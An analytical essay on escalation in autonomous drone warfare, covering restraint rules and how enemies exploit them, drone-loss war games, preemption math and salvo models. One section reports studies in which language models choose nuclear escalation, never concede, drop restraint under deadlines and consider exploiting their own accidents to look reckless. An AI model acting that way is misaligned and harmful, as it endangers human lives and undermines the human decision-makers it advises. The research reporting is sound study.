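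### Six rules and how they fail

The most obvious rule is to hold fire until hit. The software must be able to recognise a hit, which is hard because a missile, a jammer and a flat battery can all silence a drone. If 50 drones patrol the strait day and night, and each goes silent because of a fault once in 500 flying hours, the force will lose contact with two or three drones a day. Software that counts every silence as a hit will probably start a fight within a day or so. Waiting for proof, such as another drone's picture of the explosion, delays the response. The rule also lets the opponent shoot first and gives it plenty of time to move into position, and a large enough first shot could decide the battle.

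A rule of replying in proportion means holding the response gain near 1, but calculating the gain requires a common unit for measuring losses. Suppose one side sinks an uncrewed patrol boat worth $2 million and the other replies by sinking a boat of the same value with six sailors aboard. The software that ordered the reply records an even exchange, but the sailors' government will not see it that way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling advised that a reprisal should be clearly connected and proportionate to the act that provoked it, but he was writing for people who share a rough sense of what a life or a city is worth. An opponent who learns how the software values losses can also exploit those values, for instance by shooting down a cheap relay drone that carries the communications of forty others and receiving a reply scaled to the loss of one cheap drone.

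A cap on the reply needs less perception than any of the other rules, since the program only has to count its own launches, and no mistake about the enemy can break it. The two Amazon booksellers had no such limit, and their prices kept rising until someone noticed. If both sides of the strait limited themselves to ten launches an hour, a runaway exchange could involve at most twenty an hour, whatever their response gains. Counting becomes difficult when jamming splits a swarm into groups that cannot communicate. If eight groups each used the full allowance, they could launch eighty drones an hour. Engineers can prevent this by assigning each group a fixed share in advance, but then a group under attack cannot use the other groups' shares. The larger weakness is that an opponent who discovers the cap can attack with fifty drones and expect ten in return.

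Rules that spare certain targets or areas come closest to what Schelling had in mind. A designer might forbid drones to cross the middle of the strait or to attack anything with a crew. To obey the first rule, a drone needs an accurate position, but an enemy can jam satellite navigation or send counterfeit signals. A deceived drone could cross the line while recording a position behind it. To obey the second, it must detect from outside whether a boat has anyone aboard. Opponents can exploit these rules by placing launchers inside the spared area or a single sailor on every boat.

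Such a rule also fails if the designers omit something the enemy cares about, and the resulting escalation is inadvertent. Spying on a command network is one of Johnson's less clear-cut cases, because the network may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A drone that destroys a coastal radar raises the same difficulty if the radar also warns of nuclear attack.

If drones withdraw when uncertain, their software must measure its uncertainty accurately. Suppose it withdraws whenever it is less than 90 percent sure of what it sees, but the judgements it rates at 90 percent are right only 70 percent of the time. The drones will then stay in many cases where they should have left. A good decoy makes the software highly confident in a wrong identification, so it doesn't trigger a withdrawal. An opponent can also create uncertainty deliberately, and by using smoke and jamming to force a patrol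 out of a strait every morning, it could control the strait within a month without firing a shot. Withdrawal may also alarm the opponent if it thinks the drones are clearing the way for missiles.

Finally, the machine could refer any decision above a set level to a person. This requires the machine to estimate the scale of its own action correctly and to have a working radio link. An opponent can stay just below the set level, for example by destroying one drone a day. It can also cut the link when the software needs an answer, and the outcome then depends on what the machine does without one.

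Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, describes a plausible hypothetical in which the United States orders a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet in the South China Sea. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the two governments accept a ceasefire, but a submersible that nobody can contact sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a believable promise to stop. Programming the submersibles to return home after a day without contact would have saved the ceasefire, but it would also have let China disable them by jamming them for a day.

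Leys observes that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one, but Schelling's limits work only if the other side knows about them. If a government announces its cap, the enemy knows how many drones to send, yet a secret cap reassures nobody. Geographical limits have this problem least, because the enemy can see that the drones are obeying them and each side can still defend its own waters. States could agree on some limits in advance, but a designer working alone would do best to make the boundary public and keep any numerical caps secret.

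### The case for expendable machines

A force can follow rules that an enemy might exploit if it can absorb occasional losses. Robots seem to have an advantage here, because a soldier who holds fire until hit may die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a machine does not need to protect itself when a target is uncertain, and that fear and anger do not cloud its judgement. In the strait, a commander could send three of his 200 drones towards an unidentified group to find out whether it is hostile. If it is, he loses 1.5 percent of his force and nobody dies, whereas a patrol boat captain running the same test would risk the lives of his crew.

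The loss of a machine may also provoke less retaliation than the loss of a crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell with thirty minutes to advise a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical for all teams.

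All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew was 1 in 35. That is suggestive for such a small experiment, and the recorded discussions support the idea that the type of aircraft mattered. Players joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", while an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

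The teams with drones still responded to the attack. They proposed diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert, a show of force near the border and, in one case, fighter escorts with a threat of force if Katunia attacked again. Several players feared that doing nothing would invite another attack. Two of the teams that had lost a crew were also ready to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, a further risk that using drones largely avoids.

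Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. He also points to Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after the loss of the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

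### Iran and the Global Hawk

A more serious test came on June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident might have started a war but did not because the aircraft was a drone. The Global Hawk cost $130 million, so it was far less disposable than a small quadcopter. President Trump nevertheless talked about the absence of a crew rather than the money, and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.

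However, according to The Forge, Trump immediately ordered a strike on Iran and did not cancel it until less than an hour before it was due. He wrote on Twitter that a general had expected 150 deaths, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The strike was cancelled because a person weighed human deaths against the loss of a machine, not because of a rule about drones. A program that counted only the price of the equipment could have produced the opposite decision.

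The two governments also disagreed about where the aircraft had been. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, and the United States said it had stayed over international waters. Opponents can dispute whether a limit was crossed even when the limit is as clear as a boundary.

### One drone and the whole force

The Forge, by contrast, uses the same incident to argue that expendable machines create a moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they do not bear the consequences. On this view, Iran fired because the Global Hawk had no crew. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Russian pilot might not have taken that risk with a crewed aircraft.

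The essay's worst case is from February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. The Forge argues that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's strong defences.

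These cases are weaker evidence than the essay suggests, because the essay mostly infers what Iranian and Russian commanders were thinking. The 2018 exchange also partly fits Lin-Greenberg's account, since the heavier strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet. But Israel launched its first raid in response to a drone incursion, so using a drone does not guarantee a mild reply.

Lin-Greenberg accepts much of the moral hazard argument. He reports that players in another of his games were more willing to shoot at drones. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate. Leys similarly expected autonomous patrols over disputed territory to make crises more likely but less dangerous.

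This trade makes war less likely only if the danger of each clash falls by a larger factor than the number of clashes rises. Suppose two states have ten clashes a year between crewed patrols, and each has a 4 percent chance of becoming a larger fight. They can expect a larger fight about once every two and a half years. If drones halve the chance to 2 percent but raise the number of clashes to forty a year, larger fights come twice as often. Nobody has measured the chance of escalation or the number of clashes for autonomous weapons, and Lin-Greenberg's games test only whether each clash becomes less dangerous.

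The games also cover the loss of only one aircraft. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks could lead to a stronger response, especially if they reduce a state's ability to conduct operations, and that states with small fleets may reach this point sooner. This is the study's most important limit for Gubrud's argument. A commander with 200 drones can easily spare one but not 150, because the remaining 50 may be unable to defend the coast and the people who live there.

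At first, software may not be able to distinguish a drone shot down in an isolated incident from the first of 150 losses, because the two look much alike. The planning teams had half an hour, full information about who had fired, and no reason to expect another missile within seconds. They would probably have taken the loss more seriously if they had seen a hundred more missiles on a screen.

Leys adds a political argument for restraint. When a weapon might have malfunctioned, a government that does not want war can accept the claim of an accident and avoid retaliating, even if it doubts the claim. In his first scenario, a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish jet, and the United States uses the possible malfunction to resist Turkish demands for military action. But his submersibles scenario begins with an American aircraft firing on a Chinese radar for reasons nobody can establish,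 and the uncertainty leads to war. A doubtful accident therefore helps only a government that already wants to avoid war.

### Decisions made by machines

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided what to do about a lost machine. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier RAND war game in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players changed the level of autonomy to signal their resolve. Wong and colleagues recommended further games and an assessment of the escalatory potential of new systems. The report covers one game, and people imagined how the machines would behave, so the results show what experts feared in 2020 rather than how such weapons act.

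*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS paper, describes a later experiment that gave less cause for concern about the mere presence of AI. In crisis simulations held in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, though the players were again people.

Researchers have since begun to let machines make the choices. Nearly all of this work uses large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and answer in words. In the largest and most recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had eight models from American and Chinese developers advise states on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt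 to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

Half of the scenarios, 76 in all, concerned escalation. Each model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 percent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, so a model's most common answer is a poor guide to its most dangerous one. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake, and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option, raised the rate for three of them.

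The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would produce five matching answers about as often. That level of consistency may be tolerable in an adviser but not in a safety rule. Some of the variation comes from the method, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and ran the models at a setting that introduces randomness. Engineers can turn off much of that randomness, but they cannot keep the wording from varying when a model reads reports that people have written.

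In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other over many turns, whereas the benchmark tests one decision at a time. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose one of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

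| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the thirty actions involved some concession or surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The models did sometimes reduce the violence. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

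Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars began this way. In one, it had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident turned them into an all-out attack, and the opponent could not see that GPT-5.2 had intended a limited one. Some models also considered how to exploit their own accidents, since a rival who thought them reckless might back down.

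Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other feature of the games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training had taught the model to prefer restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this preference. This resembles the scoring program at the start of this section, in which a limit holds only until the stakes exceed the penalty. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

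Few studies compare language models directly with people. Payne's tournament had no human players, so he judges its rate of nuclear use against history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That comparison is rough because history contains few crises this severe and his players had little to lose. For a better one, he cites Lamparth and colleagues, who in 2024 gave the same US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. Jensen and colleagues say, more cautiously, that models can be more aggressive. In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented nations, often suddenly and unpredictably.

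### From language models to weapon software

An escalation rate from Payne or from the benchmark cannot serve as an estimate for an armed drone, because the drone's control software has little in common with a language model that plays a president. The language model reads a page about national prestige and writes a justification, while the drone's software processes radar returns and camera images, picks from a short list of manoeuvres, and may have to act within a second. A conventional program with a cap of ten launches will also apply that cap the same way every time.

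The simulations also leave out the hardest part of the six rules, which is working out from a faint radar signal whether a missile exists. Their players instead receive a written account of the crisis.

The studies are more relevant to the people and programs directing the drones than to the drones themselves. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even if people keep control of nuclear weapons. Staff officers could ask a similar model when to lift a cap or allow attacks on a spared area. Its advice might depend on how they worded the question, and a test without a deadline might not reveal what it would recommend during an ultimatum.

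Payne's games also bear on a designer's incentive to limit escalation. In one scenario about a threatened alliance, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself for forty turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even while one slowly lost territory. Claude and Gemini escalated rapidly against each other in the same scenario. Against these two models, however, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games that had no deadline, because its opponents learned that they could escalate without a strong reply.

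## Preemption and the cost of being struck first

A force that keeps to its own limits can still lose most of its weapons to an enemy's first strike. Gubrud thought the need to avoid such a defeat would override any wish for restraint, so his argument depends on how large the loss would be. If a force would lose little by being struck first, its engineers can design software that waits longer before attacking.

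### Motives for attacking first

A commander who preempts may prefer peace, but he believes that an attack is imminent and that striking first is better than striking second.

Preventive war responds to a more distant threat than preemption does. The Carnegie Council describes its rationale as the belief that war with a deeply hostile rival is inevitable, and that it will come on worse terms as the rival grows stronger. The Council accepts preemption as legitimate in principle but considers preventive war almost always a bad choice, because governments can hardly ever be certain enough that a war is inevitable. A planned surprise attack doesn't require fear, since the attacker wants something and uses surprise to get it with fewer losses.

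In the strait, a government that sees its rival arming drones and strikes within the hour is preempting. If it strikes because its rival will have 400 drones next year, it is starting a preventive war. If it wants an island and destroys its rival's drones so that its troops can land, it is carrying out a planned surprise attack.

The victim loses the same drones in all three cases, so an engineer concerned with survival must plan for them all. The motive matters for diplomacy. A government can talk a frightened rival out of preempting by convincing him that it does not intend to attack, but that assurance will not stop a rival who wants the island. Motives are hard to establish afterwards, because governments that attack first nearly always claim to have acted in self-defence.

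### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two rational opponents into a fight that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and may shoot first to protect himself. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot. The burglar can see that too, and so on.

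It looks as if each round of "he thinks that I think" should add to the danger. Schelling first tried to write this down as a series of probabilities. *P*₁ is the chance that the other man simply wants to shoot, *P*₂ the chance that he thinks I want to, *P*₃ the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and the total chance that he shoots is

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃) …

He gave this up because every term needs a fresh guess, and nothing in the formula produces the next term from the last.

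His second attempt starts by giving each side a probability that it will attack even though it should not. Both sides know both probabilities. Real governments have some such probability. Schelling (1980), in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, pointed out that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, on delegated authority, or on faulty information.

Each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. If each has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, then against an opponent who means to wait, choosing to wait has an expected payoff of 0.64 and choosing to attack 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80 percent for each, the expected payoffs are 0.04 for waiting and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack. With these payoffs, the better choice changes from waiting to attacking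 at 50 percent.

The result is less alarming than the burglar story. Below the boundary, each player can see that the other has no good reason to shoot in self-defence, so further layers of suspicion make no difference. Above it, one player has reason to attack and the other knows it, so both attack at once and war is certain.

If people instead shoot out of nervousness, the chance that each will shoot rises with the chance that the other will, and the fear does feed on itself. Suppose each side starts with a 10 percent chance of attacking and adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 20 percent. If each adds four-fifths instead, both settle at 50 percent, although the original danger was the same. Schelling showed that a calculating government can behave like a nervous one if it relies on an imperfect warning system. The more it fears an attack, the less evidence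 it will demand before firing, and the more likely it is to fire in response to a false alarm.

### One hundred drones on each side

To measure the incentive to strike first, suppose two forces have 100 armed drones each. In an attack, each drone fires once at a different enemy drone and destroys it with probability *k*. The attacked side's surviving drones then fire back in the same way.

At *k* = 0.6, the side struck first loses 60 drones, and its 40 survivors destroy 24 of the attacker's in reply. At *k* = 0.2, it loses 20, and its 80 survivors destroy 16.

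If a commander cares only about how many of his own drones he loses, his choice depends on *p*, the probability he assigns to an enemy attack. If *k* is 0.6, he loses 24 drones by striking first and an average of 60*p* by waiting, so striking first reduces his expected losses if *p* is above 24/60, or 0.4. If *k* is 0.2, *p* must be above 16/20, or 0.8. In general, a force of *N* drones loses *kN* if struck first and *k*(1 − *k*)*N* if it strikes first, so the threshold for *p* is 1 − *k*.

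This agrees with a more general rule that Schelling gave in a footnote, which compares the losses from attacking by mistake with the losses from waiting by mistake. At *k* = 0.6, a commander who attacks an enemy who would not have attacked loses 24 drones unnecessarily. One who waits for an enemy who does attack loses 36 more drones than he would have by striking first. He should strike if the probability of an enemy attack is above 24/(24 + 36), which is again 40 percent.

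The commander in this example is unusually narrow-minded because he ignores the harm done by the war itself. Suppose he considers that harm, in lives, trade or whatever else he values, as bad as losing another 100 drones. Striking first makes the harm certain, whereas waiting might avoid it.

| *k* | Lost if struck first | Lost if striking first | Threshold, counting only drones | Threshold, if war also costs 100 drones |
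|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

A commander at the other extreme cares only about coming out ahead of the enemy. At *k* = 0.6 he gains by striking whether or not he expects an attack, since he destroys 60 drones and loses 24. The 1 − *k* rule therefore applies to one set of priorities, and under others the threshold can be much higher or disappear.

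The example also assumes that a preemptive strike lands before the enemy launches. If both sides launch before either attack lands, each loses 60, and preempting has not reduced the preemptor's losses. If the preemptor has an even chance of striking first against an enemy who is about to attack, the threshold at *k* = 0.6 rises from 40 to 57 percent.

Another assumption is that a drone survives its own attack, which isn't true of one-way drones. If two forces have 100 one-way drones each, and one sends all of its drones to destroy 60 of the other's, the attacker has none left and the victim has 40. Preemption with one-way drones makes sense only if a single explosion can destroy several enemy drones, as on the crowded airfields in the earlier example, or if the target is worth far more than the drone.

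### Hughes's salvo model

The drone example is a stripped-down version of a model that naval analysts use for battles between warships armed with missiles. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculated a fleet's losses from one salvo as

losses = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

His basic equations assume that both sides fire at the same time. In *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, Armstrong (2013) had one side fire first and the other side's survivors fire back. If no shots are intercepted, one hit destroys a unit and each unit fires *k* accurate shots, Armstrong's equations give the losses of 60 and 24 in the drone example.

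In Armstrong's example, four Blue ships fight five Red ones. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and can intercept two, and three hits disable it. If Blue fires first, it disables two Red ships and loses 1.33 of its own on average. If both sides fire at once, Blue loses all four ships. With forces of this kind, a ship that fires first is worth 1.74 ships that fire second. Armstrong also applied a version of the model that includes chance to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, in which American and Japanese aircraft carriers struck each other at about the same time. The results suggest that attacking first would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier.

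The advantage of striking first disappears if either side's defences can stop everything. When Red has eight ships instead of five, it intercepts Blue's entire salvo and then destroys Blue, whoever starts. Partial defences help less. If each side in the drone example can stop 40 accurate shots, then at *k* = 0.6 the side struck first loses 20 drones and the striker loses 8. These losses are far smaller than before, but their ratio is still 0.4, so a commander who counts only drones is just as tempted to strike first. Only a commander who also counts the harm done by war itself becomes more patient, because striking first now saves fewer drones. His threshold rises from 78 to 90 percent.

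Hughes found that the risk of what he called unstable circumstances grows as a fleet's combat power increases relative to its ability to survive. He used "stable" to mean that the stronger side keeps winning, so his finding concerns how easily a stronger fleet can lose, whereas Gubrud worried about the temptation to start a war. The two are related, since powerful but easily destroyed weapons also produce a high *k*.

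He also acknowledged that such equations can predict little. In one study he summarised, Beall could reproduce historical naval battles with a simple model, but only by entering what had happened in them, including hit rates that were often unexpectedly low. Nobody knows these numbers before a battle. Suppose a commander believes that *k* is 0.6 and that the enemy is as likely to attack as not. He strikes, expecting to lose 24 drones rather than the average of 30 he would lose by waiting. If *k* is really 0.2, his bad estimate has led him to start a war and lose 16 drones, when he would have lost an average of 10 by waiting.

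### Does autonomy raise or lower *k*?

Resistance to jamming and the better hit rates already seen in Ukraine raise *k*. Coordination also affects the threshold. The example assumes that every drone attacks a different target, which 100 separate operators would find hard to arrange within seconds. If each drone chose a target at random, many would attack the same ones, and a first blow at *k* = 0.6 would destroy about 45 drones instead of 60. The survivors would destroy about 28 in reply, which puts the threshold at 62 percent. A swarm that shares out its targets perfectly lowers the threshold to 40 percent. Such waste is realistic. Hughes describes a test in which Jeffrey Cares ran 275 simulated battles between missile ships and found that duplicated targeting was one of the main reasons the results departed from the equations.

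Autonomy can also make a force harder to hit. Autonomous drones do not need a full airbase and can be stored for months in sheds or shipping containers. Software that launches them within ten seconds of a warning leaves fewer on the ground to destroy, but it will also launch them in response to some false alarms.

The balance depends on where the defender keeps his drones. If they are parked in the open, autonomy almost certainly raises *k*, since the attacker knows where they are and only has to reach and hit them. If they are hidden in two hundred garages, better guidance in the last seconds of flight does little for an attacker who doesn't know which garages to attack. He would need autonomous drones that are good at searching, which is harder.

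### Attacks without fear

Altmann and Sauer name casualty avoidance, low cost and swarming as incentives to attack first, and link these incentives to premeditated attacks, including surprise attacks. They discuss preemption separately, in a scenario where two swarms face each other in a crisis.

On casualty avoidance, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of extrajudicial killings, said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on the territory of others. Perdix, a small American drone, illustrates the point about cost. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 of them in October 2016, and the plan is to print such drones in large batches and drop them from aircraft. A swarm can overwhelm a defence by arriving from many directions at once. Each drone can carry a few hundred grams at most, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage a radar antenna.

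The same three facts affect a frightened commander, though not all in the same direction. If nobody on his side will die, war does him less harm. Reducing that harm in the example from the equivalent of 100 drones to 20 lowers the threshold at *k* = 0.6 from 78 to 55 percent. Swarming lowers the threshold further if it raises *k*. Low drone prices raise the threshold, because cheaper drones are less worth saving. If their price halves while the war remains just as damaging, the harm is equivalent to 200 drones instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 86 percent. Cheap drones therefore reduce the pressure on a government that is only afraid of losing its equipment, though they still tempt one that already wants to attack.

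### Nuclear forces and the attack of June 2025

The stakes are highest if drones can threaten the weapons a state relies on for its survival. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers swarms well suited in principle to preemptive attacks on mobile missile launchers, nuclear missile submarines, and the radars and command posts that support them. Swarms could find the launchers, suppress air defences and clear the way for missiles. A weaker nuclear power that feared such an attack might feel pressed to use its weapons before losing them.

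Johnson reports serious doubts that drones could find submarines. Small sensors are unlikely to detect a deeply submerged boat reliably, batteries limit how far drones can go, and the patrol areas are vast. But the British rear admiral John Gower suggested that a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough for a workable search, and drones could wait in the narrow waters that submarines pass through when leaving port, though they are still too slow to follow one for long. Johnson adds that swarms could also protect nuclear forces by acting as decoys or forming a wall in front of incoming missiles.

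Like Altmann and Sauer, he thinks that the mere belief that a disarming strike is possible would be destabilising, whether or not it is true. This is plausible up to a point, but a government that believes its submarines are vulnerable can test that belief with its own drones, and it has every reason to do so before risking the country by acting on it.

Ukraine showed in 2025 that small drones can reach at least one kind of nuclear force, bombers parked in the open. On June 1 its security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in trucks and launched close to the runways. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Even by the lower estimate, drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars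 each destroyed bombers of types that Russia no longer builds.

Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing this surprise attack, in a war that had already lasted more than three years. It was not preemptive, because Ukraine was not acting on a belief that Russia was about to strike first. People piloted the drones remotely for most of the flight, with software reportedly ready to take over if the signal failed. The attack is good evidence that valuable forces in known, unprotected places are easy to hit, and that distance from the border no longer protects them.

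The attack on Russia's bombers offers only limited support for Johnson's fear of nuclear escalation. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, yet Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. However, Russia's land-based missiles and submarines were untouched, so it was never close to having to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

### Making the first blow less valuable

The attacker's advantage at the Russian airbases came from the way the bombers were parked, which an owner can change. Schelling regarded dispersal, concealment and hard shelters as defences for weapons, even where they could not protect a city. He calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack.

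Concealment doubles the threshold in the drone example, from 40 to 80 percent, if each side hides its 100 drones among 200 convincing decoys. Only a third of the attacker's shots are then aimed at real drones, so the effective *k* falls from 0.6 to 0.2. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses the naval version, in which warships face missile launchers on trucks. The trucks are fragile and have no active defences, but the ships don't know exactly where they are, so they have to fire into an area. This protection lasts only while the trucks stay hidden, and a swarm that can search an area and recognise launchers would raise *k* again.

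Larger forces are also harder to disarm in a first strike. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile. An attacker would then need just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below 100, more than 800 to do the same to a force of 400, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. A treaty that lets both sides keep many missiles may therefore be safer than one that leaves each with few, contrary to what most people expect of disarmament.

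The 1 − *k* threshold is the same for equal forces of any size, because both losses grow in proportion. But a commander with a larger force has more left after a first blow. If he needs 30 drones to defend the coast and *k* is 0.8, a force of 100 leaves him with 20 and a force of 400 leaves him with 80. With 400, he can wait and see whether the attack comes, because he could still defend the coast afterwards.

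When the forces are unequal, the larger side has more reason to strike first. Suppose one side has 200 drones and the other 100, with *k* at 0.6. The larger side can send two drones against each target, destroy 84 and lose about 10 to the reply. If it waited and the enemy attacked, it would lose 60, so it has reason to strike first if it thinks the chance of attack is above 16 percent. The smaller side should wait unless it puts the chance of being attacked above 83 percent. But it can also work out its opponent's threshold, and knowing that the opponent would strike on slight suspicion could push its own estimate above 83 percent. An arms race in drones would pass through many such imbalances even if the two sides ended with equal numbers.

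When drones are cheap to replace, losing them causes a delay rather than a lasting disadvantage. At *k* = 0.6, a commander who waits and is attacked ends up 36 drones worse off than if he had struck first, and a factory making ten a day can replace them in less than four days. Russia launched an average of nearly 200 Shahed-type drones a day in the first seven months of 2026, so in a war of that size 36 drones would last a few hours. This reasoning fails if the enemy can land troops during the four days or bomb the factory.

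In Schelling's model, a side may benefit from making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed, or even from paying for its rival's alarm system, because a rival who feels safe has no reason to preempt. He compared this with two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Apart from paying for the alarm, none of these measures requires the two sides to cooperate, and any competent army already knows most of them. They weaken Gubrud's claim that the fear of preemption forces both designers to the edge. The fear has that effect if the forces are exposed, concentrated and hard to replace. A government can often avoid all three conditions, although an aircraft carrier or a large radar is difficult to hide or to replace within a week.

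### How rare preemptive wars are

History also counts against the claim. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three cases of preemption among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Even these had other causes, and historians still disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack in 1967 and whether Germany in 1914 was preempting or waging a preventive war. The Israeli attack does match the drone example at a high *k*, since Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, largely on the ground.

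Reiter's main explanation is political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own public, which can outweigh the military gain. Israel's decision six years later fits this explanation. On the morning of October 6, 1973, its leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff proposed a preemptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared losing American help. Economic models of war also suggest that the advantage of striking first rarely causes war by itself. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a course page, this advantage rarely exceeds the total cost of fighting, as it must to rule out every settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of possible settlements, so they can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

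*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher count. It classifies 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, as either preemptive or preventive, with a higher share after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. This does not refute Reiter, because nearly all of the 23 could be preventive.

The better reply to Reiter is that he counted governments' decisions to go to war, whereas Gubrud is concerned with fire that a government has delegated to machines. Preemptive shooting short of war is much more common than preemptive war. In January 1989 two US fighters shot down two Libyan ones over the Mediterranean because the American crews judged that the Libyans were about to attack. The crew of the cruiser that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 fired because they also believed an attack was coming. Neither incident would appear in a list of preemptive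 wars, since no war followed.

These incidents show that people with seconds to decide do fire first, even when their governments want peace, but that such shots need not lead to war. Both incidents were isolated, however, and a swarm that reacted as those crews did might fire a hundred times before any minister heard about it.

The political consequences that restrained Meir affect a program's decisions only if someone writes them into it. In the example, a minister who considers the consequences of war waits until he is 78 percent sure of an attack, while software that considers only drone losses fires at 40 percent. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes America's failure to exploit its early nuclear monopoly mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars, a restraint that a drone's software would also lack by default.

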